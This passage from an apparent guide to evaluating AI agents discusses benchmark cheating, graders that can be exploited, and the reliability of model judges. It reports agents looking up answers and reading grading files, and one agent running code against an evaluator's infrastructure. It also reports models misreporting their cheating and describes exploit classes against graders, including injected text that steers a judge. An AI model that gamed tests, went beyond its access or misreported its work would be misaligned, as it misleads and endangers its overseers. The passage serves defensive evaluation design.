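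The models may have been able to solve more than 26.1% of the tasks, since a model that looks up an answer might have managed without it. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt but only 8 of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues describe as a score inflated 2.4 times. Under the standard prompt it passed 20 tasks, all cleanly.

If a model can solve a share $p$ of the tasks and tries to cheat on a share $q$, whether or not it needs to, its clean solve rate is about

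$$p(1-q).$$

For Opus 4.8, $p$ is about 20/23 and $q$ was 15/23 at baseline, so the formula predicts 7 clean passes, close to the 8 observed. The clean solve rate mostly reflected how often the model looked for answers, so it is better treated as a lower bound on ability, with the pass rate as an upper bound. Cheating raised the average baseline score by about 6 percentage points, not 15, judging by what the models solved cleanly under the standard prompt.

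Even under the severe prompt, eight models produced 11 cheated passes between them. The number of tasks on which agents searched the web for solutions fell from 161 at baseline to 25, but the number on which they searched their own machine for flags or grading files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that hadn't searched their machine this way at baseline did so under the severe prompt.

In the blog post *Every Model Cheats*, which shares the paper's title, Kouremetis (2026) reported that the warning in the prompts made four models cheat more. The paper no longer supports that claim. Two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance, and most of the increases were smaller than that. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest increase, from 7 tasks with cheating attempts to 16 under the standard prompt, but this coincided with unusually long sessions and was no longer significant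 after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

An instruction works only if the model follows it, so it isn't a structural limit. It is still worth including, since it takes almost no effort and removes the excuse that nobody prohibited the shortcut. It should be specific. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes earlier findings that agents cheat less when the prompt names the forbidden channels, and that disabling network access does not by itself stop the cheating.

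### What happens when the environment is sealed

Cursor, which makes a programming tool with its own coding models, compared scores before and after blocking the usual ways for an agent to find the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes the stricter harness, which removes the project's history before the agent starts, restores it only for scoring, and blocks the network except for approved sources of software packages.

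| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard harness | SWE-bench Pro, strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor also had a model audit the 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 and concluded that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Most had found it on the public web, and a smaller number in the project's history.

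Those retrieved fixes account for about 55 points of the 87.1% score. If the model had needed all of them, its score without access would have been about 32%. It was 73%, so the model could evidently solve (or remember) most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. Access raises a score as guessing does on a multiple-choice test, so the same equation applies, with $p$ as the score without access and $1/k$ replaced by $c$, the chance that access lets the model pass a task it would otherwise fail. For Opus 4.8, $c$ is 14.1/27.0, or 52%, and for Composer 2.5 it is 45%. Some failures without access may have come from losing legitimate uses of the web, so these figures may overstate the effect of retrieval.

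The 73.0% is also close to 72.6%, the share of SWE-bench Pro tasks that remained sound on the lower of OpenAI's two counts. That may be a coincidence, but some of the lost points may come from broken tasks, because copying the developers' own fix reliably passes tests that reject most other correct solutions.

The strict harness also changed the rankings on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, for which Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rises from fifteenth to eighth, and Composer 2.5 drops from ninth to last. Cursor has an interest in these findings because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro.

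Sometimes the environment prompts an agent to search for the answer. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq, but the copy on its machine already included the fix. The agent inferred that somebody had fixed the bug and searched for the fix. The instructions also matter. Jain reports that telling the model to keep working without stopping increased the number of attempts to cheat.

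### Do more capable models cheat more?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed its own cyber evaluations and found that every model it tested had tried to cheat in at least some runs (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

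Three of AISI's five models also appear in Dreadnode's study. Each attempted to cheat more often under Dreadnode's baseline prompt than in AISI's tests, and less often under the severe prompt. AISI's tasks came with rules, so the two sets of results are reasonably consistent.

One AISI task was impossible because of a configuration error. The agent kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to access AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Evaluators who don't check that a task can be solved may therefore end up testing the security of their own systems instead of the skill they meant to measure.

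AISI also asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A model's self-report is poor evidence that it behaved honestly or succeeded at the task.

AISI saw no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and neither did Kouremetis and colleagues. However, CAISI cites an experiment with impossible versions of coding tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, and Cursor found the largest gaps in newer models. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. If two models try to cheat equally often, the one that is better at finding answers will have a more inflated score. CAISI saw this on Cybench, where GPT-5 found flags through search more often than o3 did.

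### Eight ways to expose the grader

Even if an agent never finds the answer, it may be able to influence the grader. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied earlier incidents and sorted the underlying design flaws into eight classes:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share a machine or a running program | Grade somewhere else |
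| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can open the reference solution | Keep it out of the agent's environment |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs text from the agent as part of its own program | Treat submissions as data and check their form |
| Instructions to a model judge | The answer contains text that steers the judge | Mark off the answer and fix the form of the verdict |
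| Weak text matching | A rambling answer happens to contain the right words | Require an exact or nearly exact match |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader passes work that it never properly checked | Test it with empty and malformed answers |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written | Compute the result independently |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Grant only what each task needs |

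The researchers turned the list into an automated auditor called BenchJack, which runs on a coding agent. It examines how a benchmark grades its tasks, searches for the eight flaws, and then builds a demonstration that earns the highest score it can without doing the tasks. The demonstration may use only the information and actions available to a model during a real test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90% because the benchmark mixes very different kinds of task. The number of flaws matters less than how many tasks each one affects. Most affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to invalidate the whole score.

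Isolation failures and misplaced trust were the most common main flaws, each affecting four of the ten benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the tests run in the same environment as the agent's patch. The harness restores the original test files before grading, so the edits CAISI saw had no effect. But it doesn't remove all the other files the agent may have added, and some of those can change how the test program reports its results. The comparison with the reference behaviour is still objective, but the grader reads the outcome from output the agent can influence.

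A near-perfect score from BenchJack shows what a grader would accept, but not that the models on a leaderboard exploited the same flaw. Wang and colleagues do mention one real case, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the projects' histories. Without those passes, its score would have been about 61%.

### What repairs achieved

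Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then ran BenchJack again. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack could look for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs, since the benchmarks that stayed secure had properties such as strong isolation and a strict format for results. If the agent and the grader run inside the same program, repairs can block one exploit after another without separating the two.

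"Fully patched" means that this attacker found no more exploits. Claude Code played both attacker and defender, so it may have missed the same weaknesses in both roles, and a stronger model may find them. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that after the developer removed leaked project history from SWE-bench Pro, reviewers found several more layers of cheating, some of which no change to the benchmark could prevent.

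In Thaman's sandboxed test of 13 models, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, hardening the environment reduced exploits by 87.7% in relative terms. The models had no internet access, so the figure covers grader gaming and shortcuts inside the sandbox, not online lookups.

The easiest check on Wang and colleagues' list is to run an agent that submits nothing. If it scores above zero on any task, the scoring logic has a gap. The weighted sum in the median example would have failed this check because an empty patch earned at least 35 points.

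### When the agent can study the scorer

METR's work suggests that how often models game the grader depends heavily on the type of task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite its 2025 finding that models did so in more than 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a more general set. Wang and colleagues mention the rate of more than 30% for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but omit the lower figure, which makes the behaviour look much more uniform than it was.

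Access to the scoring function plausibly explains much of the gap. An agent that can see the scoring code can look for weaknesses in it while working and test each idea against the result, whereas an agent that knows only the task has to guess what the grader will check. But the two suites also differ in subject and in what counts as success, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a visible scorer. An evaluator could measure that effect by running the same tasks with the scoring code visible to half of the agents.

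Hiding the scorer makes some tasks unrealistic, because an engineer whose job is to improve a known measure, such as a program's running time, would normally be able to measure it. The evaluator can give the agent a practice scorer and block access to the final scorer, which uses different test inputs. The agent can still learn whether its program is getting faster, but it can't tailor the program to the inputs used for the final score.

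### Grading on another machine

The most direct defence is to move the grading to an environment the agent can't reach. For the median function, an evaluator could use three machines. The agent writes the function on the first. The second receives only the finished function, runs it on the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and sends the output to the third. The third holds the expected value, 2.5, and compares the output with it, but never runs the submitted code. Even if a hostile function took over the second machine, it couldn't find the expected value or change the verdict there.

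This division is harder when tests call a large program's internal functions directly, as SWE-bench tests often do, because the tests and the submitted code have to run together. The evaluator can still start from a clean copy of the project and transfer only the agent's changes to permitted source files. The limits on files from the previous section therefore serve security as well as good style. However, they also rule out a legitimate repair that needs a new configuration file, unless the evaluator has allowed for one.

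In other tasks, such as setting up a server, the result is the state of the machine itself, which the agent can't hand over as a file. The evaluator can instead inspect the machine from outside after the agent has stopped. If that isn't possible, Wang and colleagues recommend using operating system permissions to keep the agent out of the grading files, which is a weaker barrier than a separate machine.

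A separate grader can still leak information through its replies. Of the training environments that *Avalon-M1* describes, 60 returned some form of the reference answer to the model. In SWE-rebench V2, each failed submission returned the name and result of every hidden test. An agent that can submit repeatedly may learn what the tests check from their names alone. Replying only "submission received" is safer, but it denies the agent the feedback that a developer would usually get.

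### Choosing the network rules

An offline test is easiest to defend, but it doesn't help if the answer is already on the agent's machine. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) disabled the internet for SWE-bench Pro and found that the public task files could still contain later versions of the code. The paper therefore recommends scores from copies without those versions. Deleting the project's entire history would also remove old versions that a developer might consult, so an evaluator may prefer to remove only the versions made after the task's date.

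If agents need the internet, the evaluator must either block a list of forbidden sites or allow only a list of permitted ones. The Center for AI Safety blocks GitHub addresses in its version of SWE-bench Pro and hides the project's history until grading, but warns that its fixes may not be comprehensive. Blocking fails if somebody has copied the answer to a site that isn't on the list. Cursor saw one agent find a mirror page with both the hidden tests and the reference fix. Allowing only permitted sites is stricter, but sites that distribute packages can still leak answers unless the evaluator also restricts the versions. In CAISI's tests, one way o3 got answers was to install the latest version of a library and read the repaired code.

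Installing all the necessary packages before the agent starts avoids this problem. *Avalon-M1* reports that cutting the connection entirely wasn't always possible, because setting up a task could require downloads. Its developers instead wrote rules for individual sites, pages and types of request, and tightened them after set-up, before the agent's first command. Removing the project history had not been enough, since in one audit after that change, agents still fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions.

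The harm from an open internet connection varies with the benchmark. CAISI cites a finding by Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which search agents found the correct labels online for only about 3% of questions. Both figures can be right if the 15% drop applies only to the affected questions, since losing 3% of the answers couldn't lower a total score that much.

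Restrictions can also make a test less realistic. AISI left internet access on in a later cyber evaluation because a capable human attacker would have it, and an offline test would have measured something different. But agents under test broke into real systems several times in 2026, so an evaluator who allows internet access has to protect outsiders as well as the validity of the score. Giving the model a saved copy of the relevant web pages, with the solutions removed, would keep much of the realism without a live connection, though somebody would have to assemble and check the copy.

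### Private tests and double-blind testing

Sealing the machine and hiding the grader don't help if the questions were in the model's training data. Evaluators can keep the questions private, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private games. They can also start from material that was never public. Cursor builds its benchmark by tracing code back to the requests users made to its agent.

A test is hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the company receives every prompt and can store an exact copy. Truong and colleagues point out that each use of a private test can therefore contaminate the next one. A promise not to store the prompts helps only if the evaluator trusts the company to keep it.

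The alternative used to be for the developer to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour and are among the developer's most valuable secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both kinds of disclosure. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners ran a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential tests in a protected computing environment, where Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. The questions came from MLCommons, an industry body for benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

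In systems of this kind, the processor encrypts the data so that the machine's operator can't read it, and produces a signed record of the running software. Each side can check this record against the program they agreed on before releasing its secret. The evaluator then relies on the protected hardware and the agreed program instead of the developer's word about logging, though in this pilot the environment ran on Google's own cloud service.

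"Double-blind" has a narrower meaning here than in medicine, where neither patients nor doctors know who received the treatment. The pilot protects the questions during the test, but it can't rule out that a developer obtained similar ones earlier. It also doesn't fix bad questions or weak graders. The announcement shows that such a test is possible, but it gives no scores to compare with those from an ordinary test.

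### How outsiders can check a secret test

The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders can't find the evaluator's mistakes. Specialists vetted FrontierMath, but a later review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems. Errors like these could remain in a private benchmark for years. Truong and colleagues add that a company may run a private leaderboard while selling services to the developers on it, and readers can't tell whether this influenced the choice of questions.

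One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is an account of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that its scores measure it. The proposal is based on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Its questions stay secret, but its owner publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute NIST tests face-recognition software in a similar way, using images that vendors never see and publishing detailed reports.

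This answers part of the objection. A study that compares scores with later performance can show that a test measures the wrong thing, even if no reader has seen a question, but it is much less likely to show that a particular question has the wrong answer in the key. Few AI benchmarks have evidence as good as the SAT's, and models may change before anyone has collected such evidence.

CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private. Public transcripts let SWE-bench users go back through old submissions to assess the effect of leaked project history. If the transcripts must stay secret, the evaluator can still publish the harness settings, network rules and method of checking for cheating. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) likewise asks evaluators to disclose enough for others to understand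 and trust a result.

If the evaluator picks the released subset at random, it can also be used to estimate the fault rate in the rest. Suppose outsiders examine 100 tasks from a large private set and find 10 faulty ones. The fault rate in the whole set is then probably between 5% and 18%. After each round of outside checking, the evaluator has to stop using the released tasks for scoring and write replacements. If an independent auditor examined the tasks under a confidentiality agreement instead, the evaluator could keep using them, but readers would have to trust the auditor.

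## Using a model as judge where no objective test exists

No program can check whether an explanation is clear, an argument is sound, or advice is good. Measuring these qualities requires people or a model judge, and people are slow and expensive. A designer who uses a model judge should leave it as few decisions as possible and measure how often those decisions are wrong.

Suppose the task is to write a letter advising a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit, and the prompt contains the relevant rules. A designer could narrow the judge's job as follows:

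1. A program checks what it can, such as the letter's length and whether it gives the right deadline and amount.
2. The judge gets a letter by an experienced adviser for comparison.
3. The designer splits the remaining question into yes-or-no items, such as "Does the letter tell the tenant to write to the landlord before going to court?"
4. The designer hides who wrote the letter.
5. If the judge compares two letters, it sees them in both orders.
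6. The judge comes from a developer with no model in the test.

### Programs and reference answers

The first step may remove very little. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) divided the rubrics of three benchmarks (for news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies) into 75 criteria. A Claude model looked for criteria that any of four simple programs could check, for example by detecting repeated phrases or a cut-off ending, and found none. But the programs were crude, and a designer who writes checks for a particular task, such as one for the deadline in the tenant's letter, can do better.

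The evidence is stronger for giving the judge a reference answer. In the mathematics test by Chandak and colleagues, a tiny judge with the reference answer did far better than a huge one without it. Even for open-ended work, which has no single right answer, a reference can show what a good answer contains. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives its judge a reference solution and has it score ten dimensions, including whether the model found the legal issues and how well it applied the law to the facts. The judge may mark down a sound solution that reasons differently from the reference, so *BenGER* also compares the judge with several human graders.

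Some judges accept answers with no substance even when they have a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a model they were training began to submit almost empty replies and the judge kept rewarding it. They then tested judges on ten such answers. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10% and Claude 4 under 1%. Larger models were not necessarily harder to fool, since a Qwen model a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 9%.

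A majority vote over several verdicts didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that it only compared the answer with the reference, helped substantially, as did training the judge on 20,000 opening fragments of solutions labelled as wrong. These rates come from older models and are weak evidence about current ones, but an evaluator can repeat the check in minutes by giving the judge empty, irrelevant and flattering answers and counting how many pass.

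### Yes-or-no items

*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of research reports with 2,593 criteria, compared yes-or-no grading with a three-level scale that allowed partial credit. Yes-or-no grading raised the agreement between judges and people by about 20 percentage points, to between 0.72 and 0.76 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of this gain comes simply from having fewer possible verdicts. If the verdicts are evenly spread, a judge that guesses at random scores 0.50 with two possible verdicts and 0.33 with three.

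Model judges can apply expert-written criteria about as consistently as the experts can. *PRBench* (2025) measured this on professional reasoning tasks with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini each had a κ of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.54. The experts had a κ of 0.59 with each other.

The remaining errors vary in direction. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the judges were stricter than the experts about whether a research plan met a criterion. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge was slightly lenient. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same discount to every judge's scores.

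Han and Kim tested one way to make criteria clearer. Five judges from three developers applied the original criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote those on which they disagreed most. On the news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (the estimate was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two benchmarks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. Designers who keep revising a rubric until the judges agree may get more consistent judges that are no more accurate.

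### RAND's comparison of five methods

Designers can build much more elaborate judges than this. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether the extra effort is worthwhile. They compared five methods, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges.

The judges graded 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 biology answers, and the records of agents that tried to order DNA through a supplier's software. People had already graded all of this work. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the human grade as a share of the scale, so lower is better:

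| Method | How it works | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The judge gets the whole rubric and gives one grade | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | The judge answers yes or no to each item separately | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
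| Criteria decomposition | A model splits the rubric into weighted criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | Software searches for the wording with the lowest error on artificial examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

Across the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, the single rubric had the lowest error in 14 and tied for the lowest in one. Many of its leads on essays and biology answers were small. The biggest gaps seem to come from particular prompts failing. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five judges had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 on the harmful requests, and with the optimised prompt, four had an error of 0.188 on the DNA orders. Models of such different ability are very unlikely to have the same error unless the prompt led them all to give nearly everything the same grade. A designer could have found this by reading a few dozen grades, but every extra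 step in a grading method adds another place for such a fault.

RAND's headline result is that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure comes from a comparison with two weaker judges, a small GPT-4.1 model and an older model trained for grading. Both also used the single rubric, so the figure measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence for the simple method is the comparison in the table.

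The results don't rule out using yes-or-no items written by experts. In criteria decomposition, a model derived the criteria from a rubric that people had written as a whole, and tuned the weights on artificial examples. The biology benchmark came with item lists, and the three weakest judges had lower error when they answered each item separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the whole list at once, though most of these differences are within the margin of error.

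GPT-4.1 with the single rubric also came closer to the experts' essay grades than three administrative assistants did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. It was not significantly better than three research assistants on biology. Four of the five judges were OpenAI models and none was a reasoning model, so the ranking of methods may differ for current judges.

### Hiding the author and swapping the order

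Knowing who wrote something can influence people as well as models. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. An evaluator should therefore hide the author from human graders too.

Removing the author's name may not be enough, because style can reveal who wrote an answer. One test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used answers to everyday questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched the human grade 68.1% of the time. The judges, which read the answers, matched it 65.0% to 71.7% of the time, and none was significantly better than the rule. Agreement with people on these answers therefore can't show whether a judge assessed the content or merely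 recognised ChatGPT's style.

An evaluator can remove this shortcut by measuring agreement separately for each author. Alternatively, a third model can rewrite every answer in the same style, as Chen and colleagues did in their work on self-preference bias. But rewriting can repair a confused answer or damage a clear one, and it can't be used when the test measures writing quality.

The order of answers matters only when the judge compares them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured the first answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges are to 12 biases. The rate for position bias was 52.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 8% to 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini.

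Showing the judge each pair in both orders exposes position bias. When the two verdicts conflict, evaluators usually call a tie. Suppose model A wins 26 of 100 comparisons in both orders, loses 14 in both, and gets conflicting verdicts on 60. Its win rate is 65% if the evaluator drops the ties and 56% if each counts as half a win. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that turning moderate differences in quality into ties can hide real improvements, so a report should give the number of ties as well as the win rate.

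Swapping the order of the answers is a safe correction because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, but length can be related to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried correcting for a judge's bias toward long answers on a set of summaries where people also tended to prefer the longer ones. The correction lowered the judge's score for finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

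### Do judges from different developers make the same mistakes?

Using a judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but the judge's mistakes still aren't independent of other models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlate among judges that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three developers, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.42 for three Gemini models on the same pairs. By the effective sample size formula used for correlated forecasts, the three judges from different developers provide about as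 much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found joint errors at 7.7 times the independent rate, which in this example would be about 5% of pairs, so when one judge was wrong, the other would also be wrong more than half the time.

Mistakes in the reference labels may account for much of this correlation. Suppose each judge is wrong on 4% of pairs, independently of the others, and the labels are wrong on another 4%. Each judge then appears to be wrong on about 8%, and the judges' errors appear to have a correlation of about 0.46, because judges that correctly assess a mislabelled pair are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges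 were right only about 63% of the time, so their own mistakes far outnumbered the apparent mistakes caused by wrong labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern in judges that work very differently. They tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. When ordinary language models judged the items on which the first decision model was most confidently wrong, 96% of their verdicts repeated its error, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Some of these errors may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters, since the judges gave lower marks than people did on most of the graded scales.

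A panel of strong judges may be little better than one strong judge. In *Training AI Co-Scientists*, a majority vote of three judges agreed with experts' overall preferences 69.2% of the time, while GPT-5 alone agreed 75.3% of the time. The sample had only 100 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five weaker judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

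Shared errors also affect significance tests. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, an evaluator might treat the votes as 1,000 independent observations. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' simulated comparisons, a difference was significant when votes were counted this way but not when each pair counted as one observation.

### Correcting the score with human labels

An evaluator who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct its pass rate. People grade a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing the two sets of grades gives the judge's sensitivity $s$, the share of good work it passes, and its specificity $c$, the share of bad work it fails. These equal $1-r$ and $1-a$ in the equation for hidden tests. If $q$ is the observed pass rate, solving that equation for $p$, the true share of good work, gives the estimate

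$$\hat{p} = \frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 70% of a model's outputs. The corrected estimate of the share that are good is 0.40/0.65, or about 0.62. To check this, take 1,000 outputs of which 615 are good. The judge passes about 584 of the good ones and 116 of the 385 bad ones, for a total of 700.

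The correction relies on estimates of $s$ and $c$, and these are uncertain if the human-labelled sample is small. With $n$ outputs graded by the judge, and with $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad outputs in the human-labelled sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\hat{p})^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \hat{p}^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

The evaluator can cheaply shrink the first term by having the judge grade more outputs, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. The denominator is also important. A judge that guesses at random has $s+c-1=0$, and as a judge gets closer to that point, small errors in the estimates produce enormous errors in the result. With 1,000 judged outputs, the example gives these approximate intervals:

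| Human labels | 95% interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 25 good and 25 bad outputs | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| 100 good and 100 bad outputs | 0.54 to 0.70 |
| 400 good and 400 bad outputs | 0.56 to 0.67 |

Without the correction, the interval would be 0.67 to 0.73, which is narrow but doesn't include the true value of 0.62.

If people have to grade 200 outputs anyway, the evaluator could ignore the judge and report the share that those people pass. For a random sample of 200, the interval would be about 0.55 to 0.68, slightly narrower than the one from the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues show that when $s$ and $c$ are equal, both have to be above about 85% before the corrected judge can do better than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough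 on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### When a new model makes new mistakes

A judge would save far more work if the evaluator could label one sample and reuse it for every later model. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model is much better or worse than the old one, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Those rates may well change, because specificity depends on the kind of bad work being judged.

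Suppose the old model's bad letters to the tenant were mostly vague, and the judge caught 70% of them. A new model writes bad letters that are fluent and specific but misapply the rules, and the judge catches only 40%. If half of the new model's letters are good, the judge passes $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5$, or 77.5%, of them. Correcting that pass rate with the old specificity gives an estimate of 73%, but the true rate is 50%. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error because it covers only chance variation in the samples. The old labels can't be used to detect the problem either, because they contain no examples of the new mistake.

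Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The correction with a shared sample made this worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers ($s+c-1=0.38$) than Gemma's (0.09), so no single pair of error rates could describe the judge's performance on both.

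The remedy is to label some outputs from every model under test. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the conclusion if either rate is low or differs between models. The judge's error rates can also vary within one model's outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that uneven judge performance across the test set can make results biased or unstable, and proposes estimating error rates separately for different groups of outputs.

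Prediction-powered inference is the general method for combining a few human labels with many judge verdicts. In the simplest version, the evaluator takes the judge's average score over all outputs, then adds the average human score minus the average judge score on the labelled sample. If the judge passes 70% of all outputs, and passes 8 percentage points more of the sample than people do, the estimate is 62%. The method also works for marks out of ten. A refined version, PPI++, gives less weight to a worse judge and uses only the human labels if the judge is useless.

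The labelled outputs must be representative of those the judge grades, so this method also needs a fresh sample for each model. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of the PPI++ intervals excluded the true value. If a judge can hardly distinguish a model's good answers from its bad ones, no correction can extract much information from its grades.

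### When the experts disagree

The corrections depend on human labels being right, but experts often disagree. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had already merged. If one reviewer supplies all the labels, the corrected score estimates the share of outputs that reviewer would accept, and another reviewer's labels could give a different score.

*FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, apply criteria to research reports, for a total of 4,052 items. The model judges agreed with the analysts more often (84.8% of items, κ = 0.69) than pairs of analysts agreed with each other (81.1% on average, κ = 0.62). In *BLUEX v2*, however, the judge agreed less with the two human reviewers (κ = 0.64 and 0.69) than they did with each other (κ = 0.82).

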